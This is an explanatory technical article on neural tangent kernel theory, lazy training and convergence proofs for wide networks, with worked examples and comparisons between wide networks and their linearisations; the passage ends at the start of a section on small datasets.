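# Neural tangent kernel theory, lazy training, and what the gap with real networks says about theory-based safety claims

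## What is the neural tangent kernel?

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a function that describes how a neural network's outputs change during training. It takes two inputs, such as photographs, and returns a number that measures how strongly a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, named the function and proved that as a network's layers grow infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a form that stays fixed during training. A network in that limit behaves like kernel regression, an older statistical method with an exact solution. Most networks in practical use behave differently because they adapt their internal representations to the task, which a fixed kernel doesn't allow. This difference matters in AI safety because people sometimes base claims about real systems on derivations about idealised ones.

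### Networks, features and gradient descent

A neural network computes a function $f(x;\theta)$. The input $x$ is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers inside the network, its parameters. For a simple network with one hidden layer and a single output, the function is

$$f(x;\theta)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x).$$

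Neuron $j$ computes a weighted sum of the input, $w_j\cdot x$, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to it. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network multiplies each neuron's result by an output weight $a_j$, adds up the products, and scales the sum by $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of neurons, called the width of the layer. This scaling keeps the output at a moderate size however many neurons there are. A deep network stacks several such layers.

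The numbers $\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$ are the network's hidden activations, or features, and they are the output layer's only inputs. "Feature learning", in the minimal sense used here, means that the hidden activations on a given input change during training, so the hidden layers learn something. A LessWrong post, *generalization and infinite width*, calls the name silly because it doesn't imply that the features are natural or that a person could interpret them.

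Training needs examples: $m$ inputs $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$. The squared loss measures how badly the network does on them:

$$L(\theta)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(f(x_i;\theta)-y_i\big)^2.$$

Gradient descent lowers this loss by repeatedly computing how the loss changes with each parameter and moving every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces it. Theorists usually study the limit of infinitely small steps, called gradient flow, in which the parameters change continuously over time: $d\theta/dt=-\nabla_\theta L$.

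A network's starting parameters are random, and training runs that begin from different draws generally end with different functions. In *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, Halverson (2026) therefore studies the whole collection of possible networks, including what they predict on average after long training. For very wide networks trained with squared loss, a kernel formula gives this average exactly.

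### Kernel regression on three points

A kernel is a function $k(x,x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are. It has to be symmetric, and it has to equal an inner product $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$ for some way $\phi$ of turning each input into a list of features (possibly an infinite list). Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training points:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\,k(x,x_i).$$

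Suppose the inputs are single numbers and similarity halves with every unit of distance, so that $k(x,x')=2^{-|x-x'|}$. The training inputs are 0, 1 and 2, with answers 3, 0 and 3. The similarities among the three points form the kernel matrix

$$\mathbf K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.25\\0.5&1&0.5\\0.25&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The predictions fit all three answers when $\mathbf K c=y$, which gives $c=(4,-4,4)$. At $x=0$, the prediction is $4-2+1=3$, which matches the training answer. At a new input, $x=3$, the similarities to the training points are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so the prediction is $0.5-1+2=1.5$. In general, the prediction at $x$ is $k(x)^{\top}\mathbf K^{-1}y$, where $k(x)$ lists the similarities between $x$ and the training points.

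A person who saw the answers 3, 0, 3 might guess that they alternate and predict 0 at $x=3$. This kernel can't make that prediction, because at $x=3$ it gives half the answer at the nearest point. By $x=10$ its prediction has fallen to about 0.01. The data determine the weights $c_i$ but don't affect which inputs count as similar. The choice of kernel fixes that in advance, along with the method's inductive bias, which is its tendency to pick some functions over others that fit the training data equally well.

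### Deriving the kernel of a network

Gradient flow moves the parameters, and what one wants to know is how the outputs move. By the chain rule, the output at any input $x$ changes at the rate $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot d\theta/dt$. The gradient of the squared loss is a sum over training examples, each contributing its error times $\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta)$. Putting the two together gives

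$$\frac{d f(x;\theta_t)}{dt}=-\sum_{i=1}^{m}K_t(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i;\theta_t)-y_i\big),$$

$$K_t(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_t).$$

The function $K_t$ is the neural tangent kernel. It is a kernel because it is an inner product of feature vectors, where each input's feature vector is the parameter gradient at that input. The equation describes training in function space, meaning that it tracks the outputs directly and the parameters appear only inside the kernel. If the network's output on training example $x_i$ is too high, training on that example lowers the output at $x$ in proportion to $K_t(x,x_i)$ and to the size of the error. If $K_t(x,x_i)$ is zero, training on $x_i$ does not change the output at $x$.

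Nothing in this derivation requires a wide network. It holds for any differentiable network under gradient flow, and one can compute $K_t$ for an actual finite network at any moment of its training. Researchers call the result the empirical NTK. For the one-hidden-layer network above it comes to

$$K(x,x')=\frac1n\sum_{j}\sigma(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x')+\frac{x\cdot x'}{n}\sum_{j}a_j^2\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x').$$

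The part with $\sigma$ comes from adjusting the output weights $a_j$, and the part with the derivative $\sigma'$ comes from adjusting the hidden weights $w_j$. Both are averages over neurons. An average over many random neurons hardly depends on which ones were drawn, which hints at why width helps.

### A moving kernel and a constant one

The function-space equation is generally not linear, although it looks linear, because the kernel depends on the parameters, which change during training. The kernel at initialization is also random, because the parameters' starting values are.

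A network with two parameters, $f(x)=a\,w\,x$, trained on a single example, $x=1$ with answer 4, shows how much this can matter. Its kernel is $(a^2+w^2)\,xx'$. If both parameters start at 1, the kernel starts at $2xx'$. Gradient flow raises $a$ and $w$ together until each equals 2 and the network fits the example, by which point the kernel has grown to $8xx'$. A prediction based on the initial kernel would therefore underestimate the final speed of training by a factor of four. If both parameters start at 0.5, the factor is sixteen. Computing the kernel at time $t$ requires the parameters at time $t$, so the network must already have been trained up to that point.

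Larger networks show the same drift, but it shrinks as they widen. Jacot and colleagues trained depth-four networks at two widths, from ten random starts each, and compared the kernel before training and after 200 steps. The kernel had visibly inflated at width 500 but stayed almost fixed at width 10,000, where it also varied less between random starts.

Suppose, then, that the kernel really is constant. Write $r$ for the list of errors on the training examples. The function-space equation becomes $dr/dt=-\mathbf K r$, with solution $r(t)=e^{-\mathbf K t}r(0)$. Certain patterns of error, the eigenvectors of $\mathbf K$, keep their shape and merely shrink, each at its own exponential rate $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue that belongs to the pattern. Any other set of errors is a mixture of these patterns. The kernel matrix from the three-point example has the following ones:

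| Pattern of errors at 0, 1 and 2 | Eigenvalue | Time until 1% of the error remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1.19, 1 (all in the same direction) | 1.84 | 2.5 |
| 1, 0, −1 (a tilt) | 0.75 | 6.1 |
| 1, −1.69, 1 (a zigzag) | 0.41 | 11.3 |

Smooth errors disappear before jagged ones. The spread of eigenvalues can be far wider on real data. For a batch of 512 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues computed leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The largest belongs to a pattern that is nearly the same for every image, so under a constant kernel a network would learn the overall average about 42 times as fast as the next component. They took this ordering as a theoretical reason for early stopping, the practice of ending training before the fit is perfect, because the components left unfitted are typically the noisier ones.

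If training runs on forever and the kernel matrix is invertible, the errors on the training examples go to zero and the network ends at

$$f_\infty(x)=k(x)^{\top}\mathbf K^{-1}y+\Big(f_0(x)-k(x)^{\top}\mathbf K^{-1}y_0\Big),$$

where $f_0$ is the random function the network computed at the start and $y_0$ lists its values on the training inputs. The term containing $y$ is ordinary kernel regression. The bracket is a remnant of the random start. It vanishes at the training points and, for wide networks, averages out to zero over many random draws, which leaves kernel regression as the mean prediction.

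One way to get an exactly constant kernel is to replace the network by its linearisation, the first-order Taylor expansion in the parameters around the starting point $\theta_0$:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This function is linear in $\theta$, so its gradient with respect to $\theta$ and its kernel stay constant during training. It can still be a very complicated function of $x$. Its features are the entries of $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$, which are fixed before training starts, and training changes only how much weight each one gets.

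### From random networks to trained ones

The theory began with untrained networks. In the mid-1990s Radford Neal, who worked on Bayesian methods for neural networks, studied what happens to a network with one hidden layer and random weights as its width goes to infinity. The output is a sum of independent contributions, one per neuron, so by the central limit theorem it follows a normal distribution in this limit. The outputs at any finite set of inputs are also jointly normal, which makes the network a random function called a Gaussian process. Its mean and covariance function determine it completely. The covariance function is a kernel that measures how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. If the output weights in Neal's network have variance 1, this kernel equals their contribution to the NTK at infinite width.

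This limit was convenient for statisticians. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, derived explicit covariance functions for two kinds of hidden unit and noted that, paradoxically, infinite networks may be easier to compute with than finite ones. Neal himself found the limit disappointing because infinite networks of this sort have no hidden units that represent hidden features, and many people regarded such units as the interesting part of neural network learning.

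Two groups extended the result to deep networks some twenty years later. In *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017) took the width of each layer to infinity in turn and computed each layer's covariance from that of the layer below. In *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) proved convergence when all layers widen together, for any nonlinearity that grows at most linearly, which includes the ReLU and nearly every other nonlinearity in common use.

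One can also make predictions with a Gaussian process by treating it as a prior over functions and updating it on the training data by Bayes' rule. The average prediction is again the kernel regression formula, with an extra term if the labels are noisy. Lee and colleagues compared these predictions with those of networks trained in the ordinary way on MNIST and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The accuracy of the trained networks approached that of the Gaussian process as width increased. But Bayesian updating is a different procedure from gradient descent, and the Gaussian process limit did not provide an equation for how gradient descent changes a deep network.

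Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved that, under the $1/\sqrt{n}$ scaling, the NTK of an infinitely wide network is deterministic at initialization and stays constant over any fixed training time in which the accumulated errors stay bounded. The limiting kernel depends on the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the variance of its initial parameters, but not on the labels. The hidden weights still contribute to learning because each activation shifts by a vanishing amount, and these shifts add up across infinitely many neurons to a real change in the output. But there is no feature learning in the minimal sense, since the activation of any given neuron on a given input doesn't change in the limit. *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2024) describes the hidden representations in this limit as static, and contrasts it with a different scaling under which features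 change even at infinite width.

### What theorists hoped to explain

Two old puzzles made the result exciting. The first was why training works at all. A neural network's loss is a non-convex function of its parameters, meaning that it isn't a simple bowl with one lowest point. This is true even of the two-parameter network $f(x)=a\,w\,x$. Its loss, $\tfrac12(aw-4)^2$, is zero all along the curve $aw=4$ and has a saddle point at $a=w=0$, where the gradient is zero, so gradient descent started there would never move. Deep networks have many saddle points, and nobody had a general proof that gradient descent gets past them.

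The squared loss is, however, convex as a function of the outputs, and the NTK describes training in terms of outputs. Under the function-space equation, the loss changes at the rate $dL/dt=-r^{\top}\mathbf K_t r$. If the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix stays above some positive number $\lambda$ throughout training, the loss falls to zero at least as fast as $e^{-2\lambda t}$, even if it is non-convex in the parameters. Jacot and colleagues proved that the limiting kernel is positive definite, so that every eigenvalue is above zero, when the training inputs are distinct points on a unit sphere, the nonlinearity is not a polynomial and the network has at least one hidden layer. Non-convexity therefore stops being an obstacle for very wide networks. The eigenvalue condition is weaker than requiring a constant kernel, so the argument can still hold if the kernel changes somewhat during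 training. A proof must still show that the smallest eigenvalue stays above $\lambda$, and large width makes this easy.

The other puzzle was generalisation, good performance on inputs outside the training set. Large networks often have more parameters than training examples and can fit even randomly assigned labels. Classical statistics would lead one to expect overfitting, yet networks trained on real labels do well on new data. Jacot and colleagues pointed out that kernel methods can also fit random labels and still do well on new data when trained on real ones. If wide networks are kernel methods, their generalisation can be explained by studying kernel regression, which looks far more tractable because its prediction is given by a formula. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) says the theory revived research on kernel regression because results about the kernel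 method carry over to sufficiently wide networks.

According to this theory, a very wide network generalises well when its kernel, before training, already treats inputs with similar answers as similar. Its generalisation comes from the architecture and the initialisation, not from anything the hidden layers learned from the data. Atanasov and colleagues report a widespread belief that feature learning is responsible for deep learning's impressive performance. If that belief is right, a kernel account of generalisation can be correct for the networks it describes and still miss much of what makes ordinary networks work.

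## Why do very wide networks train as if they were linear?

Very wide networks train almost as if they were linear in their parameters because no parameter has to move far. Small changes across thousands of neurons add up to the needed change in the output, and over such short distances a network barely differs from its linearisation. How far the parameters move depends on the factor in front of the sum over neurons, which matters more than the width itself.

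### How far each weight moves

Take the one-hidden-layer network from the previous section, with hidden weights $w_j$, output weights $a_j$ and a factor of $1/\sqrt n$ in front of the sum over neurons. Let all its weights start at order one, meaning that their typical size doesn't depend on $n$. The dataset and the training time also stay fixed as $n$ grows. The output depends on the weights of neuron $j$ through the derivatives

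$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}=\frac{\sigma(w_j\cdot x)}{\sqrt n},\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_j}=\frac{a_j\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,x}{\sqrt n},$$

which are both of order $1/\sqrt n$. Gradient flow moves each weight at a rate equal to the errors times these derivatives, so by the end of training each weight has moved by order $1/\sqrt n$. The effect of that movement on the output is the movement times the derivative, or order $1/n$. There are $n$ neurons, so together they change the output by order one.

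This sum is right only if the contributions don't cancel. Before training, the output is a sum of $n$ terms of size $1/\sqrt n$ whose random signs make them mostly cancel, so it is typically of order one rather than $\sqrt n$. During training, the changes add up because gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error. With a single training example, each weight changes the output on that example at a rate of minus the error times the square of the output's derivative with respect to that weight. These squares are never negative, so the changes all push the output in the same direction.

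The kernel is an average over neurons of products such as $\sigma(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x')$. Each product shifts by order $1/\sqrt n$ during training, so the average shifts by at most that order. The linearisation also leaves out a curvature term for each neuron, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$ (the prefactor) times $1/n$ (the squared movement). These $n$ terms add up to at most order $1/\sqrt n$.

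Suppose the neurons are linear, $\sigma(z)=z$, and the network trains on one example, $x=1$ with answer 4. Every $a_j$ starts at 1. Half of the $w_j$ start at 1 and half at −1, so the output starts at zero. Gradient flow has an exact solution because $a_j+w_j$ grows and $a_j-w_j$ shrinks by the same factor in every neuron. When the output reaches $f$, the kernel at $x=1$ equals $2\sqrt{1+f^2/n}$.

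| | $n=100$ | $n=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Final $a_j$ where $w_j$ started at 1 | 1.215 | 1.020 |
| Final $a_j$ where $w_j$ started at −1 | 0.823 | 0.980 |
| Average change in output per neuron | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Total change in output | 4 | 4 |
| Growth of the kernel | 7.7% | 0.08% |

In the wider network, the weights move about ten times less, as the scaling argument predicts, but the kernel moves about a hundred times less. At width 100, $a_j^2$ rises by 0.477 in the neurons that grow and falls by 0.323 in those that shrink, so most of the change cancels in the average.

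Random networks have the same cancellation, because their output weights are as likely to be negative as positive. To first order, the change in the kernel is an average of $n$ terms of size $1/\sqrt n$ with random signs, which is typically of order $1/n$. The proof by Jacot and colleagues doesn't use this cancellation and bounds the change by order $1/\sqrt n$. For deep networks the terms are harder to count. Ethan Dyer and Guy Gur-Ari, in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, counted them heuristically with diagrams from particle physics and got order $1/n$. Jiaoyang Huang and Horng-Tzer Yau then proved this rate, under conditions on the data and the nonlinearity, in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*. The hierarchy is a chain of equations in which the kernel's rate of change depends on a similar function of three inputs, whose rate of change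 depends on a function of four inputs, and so on.

### Closing the circle in the proof

The scaling argument assumes that the weights and errors stay at order one throughout training, which is part of what a proof has to establish. Larger weights lead to larger derivatives, which make the weights move faster, so in principle their growth could accelerate.

Convergence proofs usually handle this by contradiction. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix at the start, and suppose that it first falls to $\lambda/2$ at some time $T$. Until $T$, the errors shrink at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t/2}$, so the accumulated error is at most $2\|r(0)\|/\lambda$, where $r(0)$ is the vector of initial errors. Each weight moves by at most the accumulated error times a factor of order $1/\sqrt n$. If $n$ is large enough, these movements are too small to halve the smallest eigenvalue.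 The eigenvalue therefore never falls to $\lambda/2$, and the bounds hold for all time.

This argument gives a sufficient width. With $m$ training examples whose errors are of order one, each weight moves by at most order $m/(\lambda\sqrt n)$, and each entry of the kernel matrix changes by at most the same order. Changing every entry of an $m\times m$ matrix by $\epsilon$ can shift its eigenvalues by up to $m\epsilon$. So the argument holds if $m^2/(\lambda\sqrt n)$ is well below $\lambda$, which means a width of order $m^4/\lambda^4$. Ignoring constants and setting $\lambda=1$, this is 10,000 neurons for ten examples and a trillion for a thousand. The argument applies to smooth nonlinearities, since the estimate of the kernel's change uses the second derivative of $\sigma$.

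Jacot and colleagues closed the circle differently. They fixed a training time in advance and tracked a quantity $A(t)$ that combines the sizes of a neuron's weights and activations with how far these have moved. Its growth rate is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt n$ times the current error times $A(t)$ itself. By Grönwall's lemma, a standard result about such inequalities, $A$ can then grow by at most a factor of

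$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{C}{\sqrt n}\times\text{accumulated error}\Big),$$

which tends to one as $n$ grows. The proof proceeds by induction, one layer at a time. This version doesn't need a positive $\lambda$, but it doesn't show that the network fits the data either.

### What the theorems assume

The theorem of Jacot and colleagues assumes a fully connected network with a smooth nonlinearity, a finite dataset and gradient flow, in addition to a fixed training time and a bounded accumulated error. Squared loss meets the condition on the error because the errors can only shrink. The theorem takes the layers to infinite width one after another, which simplifies the proof. It doesn't strictly cover the ReLU, which has a kink at zero, but Jacot and colleagues used the ReLU in their experiments and didn't think the smoothness assumption was essential.

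Actual networks have finite width, and people train them in finite steps. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, proved that gradient descent fits the training data perfectly in a deep ReLU network of sufficient finite width, provided that all training inputs are at least some distance $\delta$ apart. The width must exceed a polynomial in the number of examples $m$, the depth $D$ and $1/\delta$. The learning rate must be small. It must also be inversely proportional to the width, because they put the scaling in the initial weights instead of in a factor of $1/\sqrt n$ in front of the sum. The number of steps is then also polynomial in these quantities, and the loss falls exponentially. The result extends to training on random batches, to convolutional and residual networks, and to other smooth losses. These include the cross-entropy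 loss common in classification, for which they guarantee 100% training accuracy.

Their proof handles the kinks by counting. If the weight matrices of the hidden layers have moved by at most $\omega$ (measured by how much the change can stretch a vector), then the share of neurons in any layer that switch on or off for a given input is at most of order $\omega^{2/3}D$. For small $\omega$ nearly every neuron stays on the side of the kink where it began. Inside this neighbourhood, for a network with one output,

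$$\|\nabla L\|^2\;\ge\; c\,\frac{\delta\, n}{m^2}\,L,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The gradient can't be small while the loss is large, so the neighbourhood contains no saddle points or poor local minima in which training could get stuck. Gradient descent reaches a solution before it leaves.

The bound on how much the kernel changes is weaker than for smooth networks. Allen-Zhu and colleagues bound the relative change by order $\omega^{1/3}D^3$. Since $\omega$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$, the bound shrinks only like $n^{-1/6}$, so increasing the width from 100 to 10,000 reduces it by a factor of about 2.2.

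Simon Du and colleagues proved similar theorems at about the same time. Allen-Zhu and colleagues, comparing this rival work with their own, wrote that it applies to smooth nonlinearities, squared loss and gradient descent on the full dataset. The guaranteed training time is polynomial in $m$ and $1/\lambda$. It grows exponentially with depth for fully connected networks but only polynomially for residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input. Allen-Zhu and colleagues objected that $\lambda$ itself depends on the number of examples and the depth, and that Du's group had shown only that it is positive, not how small it might be.

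### How wide is wide enough?

A width that is polynomial in the number of examples can still be very large. *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives the width required by the theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues as order $m^{24}D^{12}$ and lowers it to $m^{8}D^{12}$. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU* (2021) treats the depth as a constant and requires only one layer of order $m^3$ neurons, while the other layers can be much narrower. The table shows the widths these conditions imply for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 if every factor other than $m$ equals one.

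| Analysis | Width required | Width for 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | $m^{24}$ | $6\times10^{112}$ |
| *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* | $m^{8}$ | $4\times10^{37}$ |
| *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU* | $m^{3}$, in one layer | $1.3\times10^{14}$ |

For comparison, the widest convolutional layers of VGG-11, a standard image classifier, have 512 channels (the convolutional counterpart of neurons), so these theorems do not apply to such networks.

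The theorems give widths that are sufficient, and nobody claims they are necessary, so they don't show that ordinary networks are far from linear. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that their polynomials are too large for practical use and attributed most of the excess to a worst-case treatment of the ReLU's kinks. Trained weights depend on their random starting weights in a way that is hard to describe, so the proof has to cover every set of weights near the starting ones.

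Stronger assumptions about the data also greatly reduce the required width. In *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (2019), the width grows only like a power of $\log m$ under a separation assumption on the data, but is of order $m^{12}D^{22}$ under a weaker non-degeneracy condition. The required width therefore depends heavily on how hard the labels are to fit, and no single threshold defines a "wide" network.

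Allen-Zhu and colleagues report that in practice the weights often move outside the neighbourhood in which their proof works, which is better evidence that the theorems don't explain ordinary training. When they plotted the loss around the training path of VGG and residual networks on CIFAR-10, the gradient stayed large and following it still lowered the loss, and the proof doesn't explain why training succeeded there.

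In *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) say the popular explanation that training is easy because networks have more parameters than examples is essentially conjectural outside the linear regime. They point out that a large parameter count can't be enough on its own, since only ten of a model's million parameters might affect its output.

### Scale rather than width

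In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) called training "lazy" when a model follows its linearisation until the end. They argued that this behaviour comes from the scale of the model's output rather than from its width, which researchers had focused on. Increasing the width is one way to get a large scale, but other ways work even for models with very few parameters.

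Their criterion comes from looking at one small step of gradient descent. The step lowers the loss by some fraction, and it also changes the model's derivative with respect to its parameters by some fraction. Training is lazy if the loss falls substantially while the derivative hardly changes. For squared loss, this happens when

$$\kappa=\|f(\theta_0)-y\|\;\frac{\|D^2f(\theta_0)\|}{\|Df(\theta_0)\|^2}$$

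is much smaller than one. Here $f(\theta_0)-y$ is the initial error, and $Df$ and $D^2f$ are the first and second derivatives with respect to the parameters. A large initial error means that there is a long way to go. A large first derivative means that small movements go a long way, and a small second derivative means that the first derivative stays nearly constant in the meantime. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model can train lazily even when $\kappa$ is large.

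Multiplying the model's output by a constant $\alpha$ also multiplies both derivatives by $\alpha$, but the first derivative is squared in the denominator, so the ratio shrinks by a factor of $\alpha$. If the output starts at zero, the initial error doesn't change, so the criterion $\kappa$ is proportional to $1/\alpha$ and a large enough $\alpha$ makes almost any smooth model lazy. If the initial output were not near zero, multiplying it by $\alpha$ would increase the initial error too and cancel the benefit.

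The two-parameter model $f=\alpha(aw-1)$ is enough to show this. Both $a$ and $w$ start at 1, so the output starts at zero, and training moves it towards 4. The criterion is $\kappa=2/\alpha$. Training ends at $aw=1+4/\alpha$, and the kernel, $\alpha^2(a^2+w^2)$, grows by a fraction of $4/\alpha$. With the same two parameters, the kernel therefore grows to five times its initial value when $\alpha=1$, but by only 4% when $\alpha=100$ and 0.04% when $\alpha=10{,}000$.

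The same calculation explains what width does. One can write the factor $1/\sqrt n$ as $\sqrt n\times 1/n$, so that the network is an average over neurons multiplied by $\sqrt n$. The random signs of the output weights keep the initial output at order one despite this large multiplier. For a two-layer network with a general factor $s(n)$ in front of the sum, Chizat and colleagues showed that the average value of $\kappa$ is at most of order

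$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{n\,s(n)}.$$

With $s(n)=1/\sqrt n$, both terms of the bound equal $1/\sqrt n$, so the bound is 0.2 at width 100 and 0.02 at width 10,000, up to a constant. With $s(n)=1/n$, the second term equals 1 at every width, so the neurons can still move even in very wide networks.

Large initial weights have the same effect as a large $\alpha$. In a ReLU network with $q$ layers and no biases, multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^q$, so doubling the initial weights of a five-layer network multiplies its output by 32. As with a large $\alpha$, this leads to lazy training only if one keeps the initial output small, for instance by subtracting it from the network's output throughout training.

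Chizat and colleagues proved theorems supporting the criterion. Over a fixed training time, if the output starts at zero, the parameters move by order $1/\alpha$ and stay within order $1/\alpha^2$ of the path the linearised model would take. The outputs of the two models differ by order $1/\alpha$. These results don't assume that the model has more parameters than examples. If it does, and the loss is strongly convex, such as squared loss, the agreement lasts for all time and the model fits the data. Without more parameters than examples, lazy training still converges, but it may reach a local minimum even though better parameters exist further away.

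Agreement until the very end of training is a stricter requirement than a small $\kappa$. The squared first derivative in $\kappa$ is the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, which governs the fastest part of training. Misiakiewicz and Montanari derive a condition under which a network has a perfect fit close to the one its linearisation would find. A version of it has the same form as $\kappa$, with the smallest eigenvalue in place of the largest:

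$$\frac{\|f(\theta_0)-y\|\;\ell}{\lambda}\le\frac14,$$

where $\ell$ measures how quickly the first derivative changes as the parameters move. If the eigenvalues are very unequal, as they were for the MNIST digits, a network can satisfy the first condition easily and fail the second.

### What lazy training costs

Chizat and colleagues also tested whether lazy training is desirable. They generated data with a small "teacher" network of three ReLU neurons and trained a larger "student" of the same type to imitate it. In a two-dimensional example with 15 training points and 20 student neurons, the student's neurons moved until they pointed in the teacher's three directions when the initial weights were small. When the initial weights were large, the neurons barely moved, yet the student fitted the training points about as well.

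The difference showed up on new data. In 100 dimensions, with 1,000 training points and 50 student neurons, the test error rose as the initial weights grew, then levelled off at exactly the error of the linearised model. The width was the same throughout, so it can't have caused the difference. Overfitting late in training doesn't explain it either, because the lazy students did badly even when training was stopped at the best moment.

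Their other experiments used CIFAR-10. They trained VGG-11 with its initial output subtracted and raised $\alpha$ in steps from 1, the standard setting, to $10^7$. Test accuracy dropped considerably and then levelled off. To check whether training was lazy, they measured the share of neurons that were active on the same inputs before and after training, which should be close to 100% if the network behaves linearly. They then widened the networks as far as their hardware allowed, to eight times the usual number of channels for VGG-11 and seven times for ResNet-18, a residual network.

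| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, lazy ($\alpha=10^7$) | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide ResNet-18, lazy ($\alpha=10^7$) | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Wide ResNet-18, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |

The lazy networks even did worse than older methods that never learn features, for which Chizat and colleagues cite 84.2% (random features) and 82.3% (hand-designed features). They concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult tasks. They accepted that sufficiently wide networks with standard initialisation become lazy, but argued that the networks that perform well are far from that limit.

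The teacher-student experiments support this conclusion more cleanly than the image experiments. The lazy VGG-11 misclassified 39% of its own training images, although it had far more parameters than examples. Chizat and colleagues attributed this to poor conditioning, meaning that the eigenvalues are so unequal that some errors shrink extremely slowly. So part of the 28-point gap in test accuracy comes from training that was far from finished, not from the limits of fixed features. A linearised convolutional network designed to avoid the conditioning problem had already reached 77.4%, and Chizat and colleagues left open whether further changes could make such networks competitive.

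## Which predictions of the kernel theory held up?

The kernel theory accurately predicts how sufficiently wide networks train, and it predicts how many examples kernel regression needs to learn a given function. Researchers have checked both predictions on real images and synthetic data. Classifiers built on the NTK also do well on small datasets, though no better than an older kernel once both are carefully tuned. Most of these tests used kernel machines or networks wide enough to train lazily, so they confirm the theory mainly where its assumptions hold.

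### Wide networks and their linearisations

The theorem of Jacot and colleagues describes networks with infinitely wide layers. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) bounded the error of the linear approximation at large finite width. Their theorem covers fully connected networks trained with squared loss on a fixed dataset. If the learning rate is below $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernel matrix, then with high probability the outputs of the network and its linearisation differ by at most order $1/\sqrt n$ throughout training, where $n$ is the layer width. The result also holds for the standard parameterisation, which puts the width scaling in the initial weights, if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

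They then trained several networks and compared each with its linearisation.

| Network | Width | Training data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 5 hidden layers | 2,048 | 256 CIFAR-10 images (horses and planes) | Squared |
| Convolutional, 3 hidden layers | 512 channels | 128 CIFAR images (two classes) | Squared |
| Wide residual network | 1,024 channels | All 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | Squared |
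| Fully connected, 2 hidden layers | 2,048 | 50,000 MNIST images | Cross-entropy |

The loss curves nearly coincided, and so did the outputs on individual images. For the first network, Lee and colleagues computed the linearization's whole trajectory without training it. They used the exponential solution for a constant kernel, which requires only the kernel and the outputs at initialization.

The theory also predicts how much the outputs of networks with different random starts will vary. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks of width 8,192 on 128 examples, and the mean and spread of their outputs matched those of the predicted normal distribution throughout training. Bayesian updating of the Gaussian process gave a visibly different distribution.

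Another experiment measured how much the kernel changed over 131,072 training steps on 128 MNIST images. The relative change fell roughly as $1/n$ with width $n$, the rate that Dyer and Gur-Ari had derived heuristically. The random draw of the initial weights has a larger effect, shifting the kernel by order $1/\sqrt n$ from its infinite-width form. This explains why the empirical NTK at initialization predicted the training of finite networks better than the infinite-width kernel did.

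Lee and colleagues chose widths large enough for close agreement and kept the learning rates small. The error grew as they increased the dataset from 32 to 4,096 examples, and reducing it required wider networks. With cross-entropy loss, some outputs keep growing throughout training, so an early gap between the two models can become large.

Lee and colleagues concluded that a surprising number of realistic networks may be operating in the linear regime. Their best evidence is the wide residual network, because it had a practical architecture and trained on the full dataset with momentum and small random batches. But it had 1,024 channels in every layer, which is a lot, and even great width doesn't guarantee lazy training. Chizat and colleagues widened VGG-11 to as many as 4,096 channels in a layer, and standard training still gave a far more accurate network than lazy training did. Lee and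 colleagues left networks with large learning rates to future work.

### Small datasets

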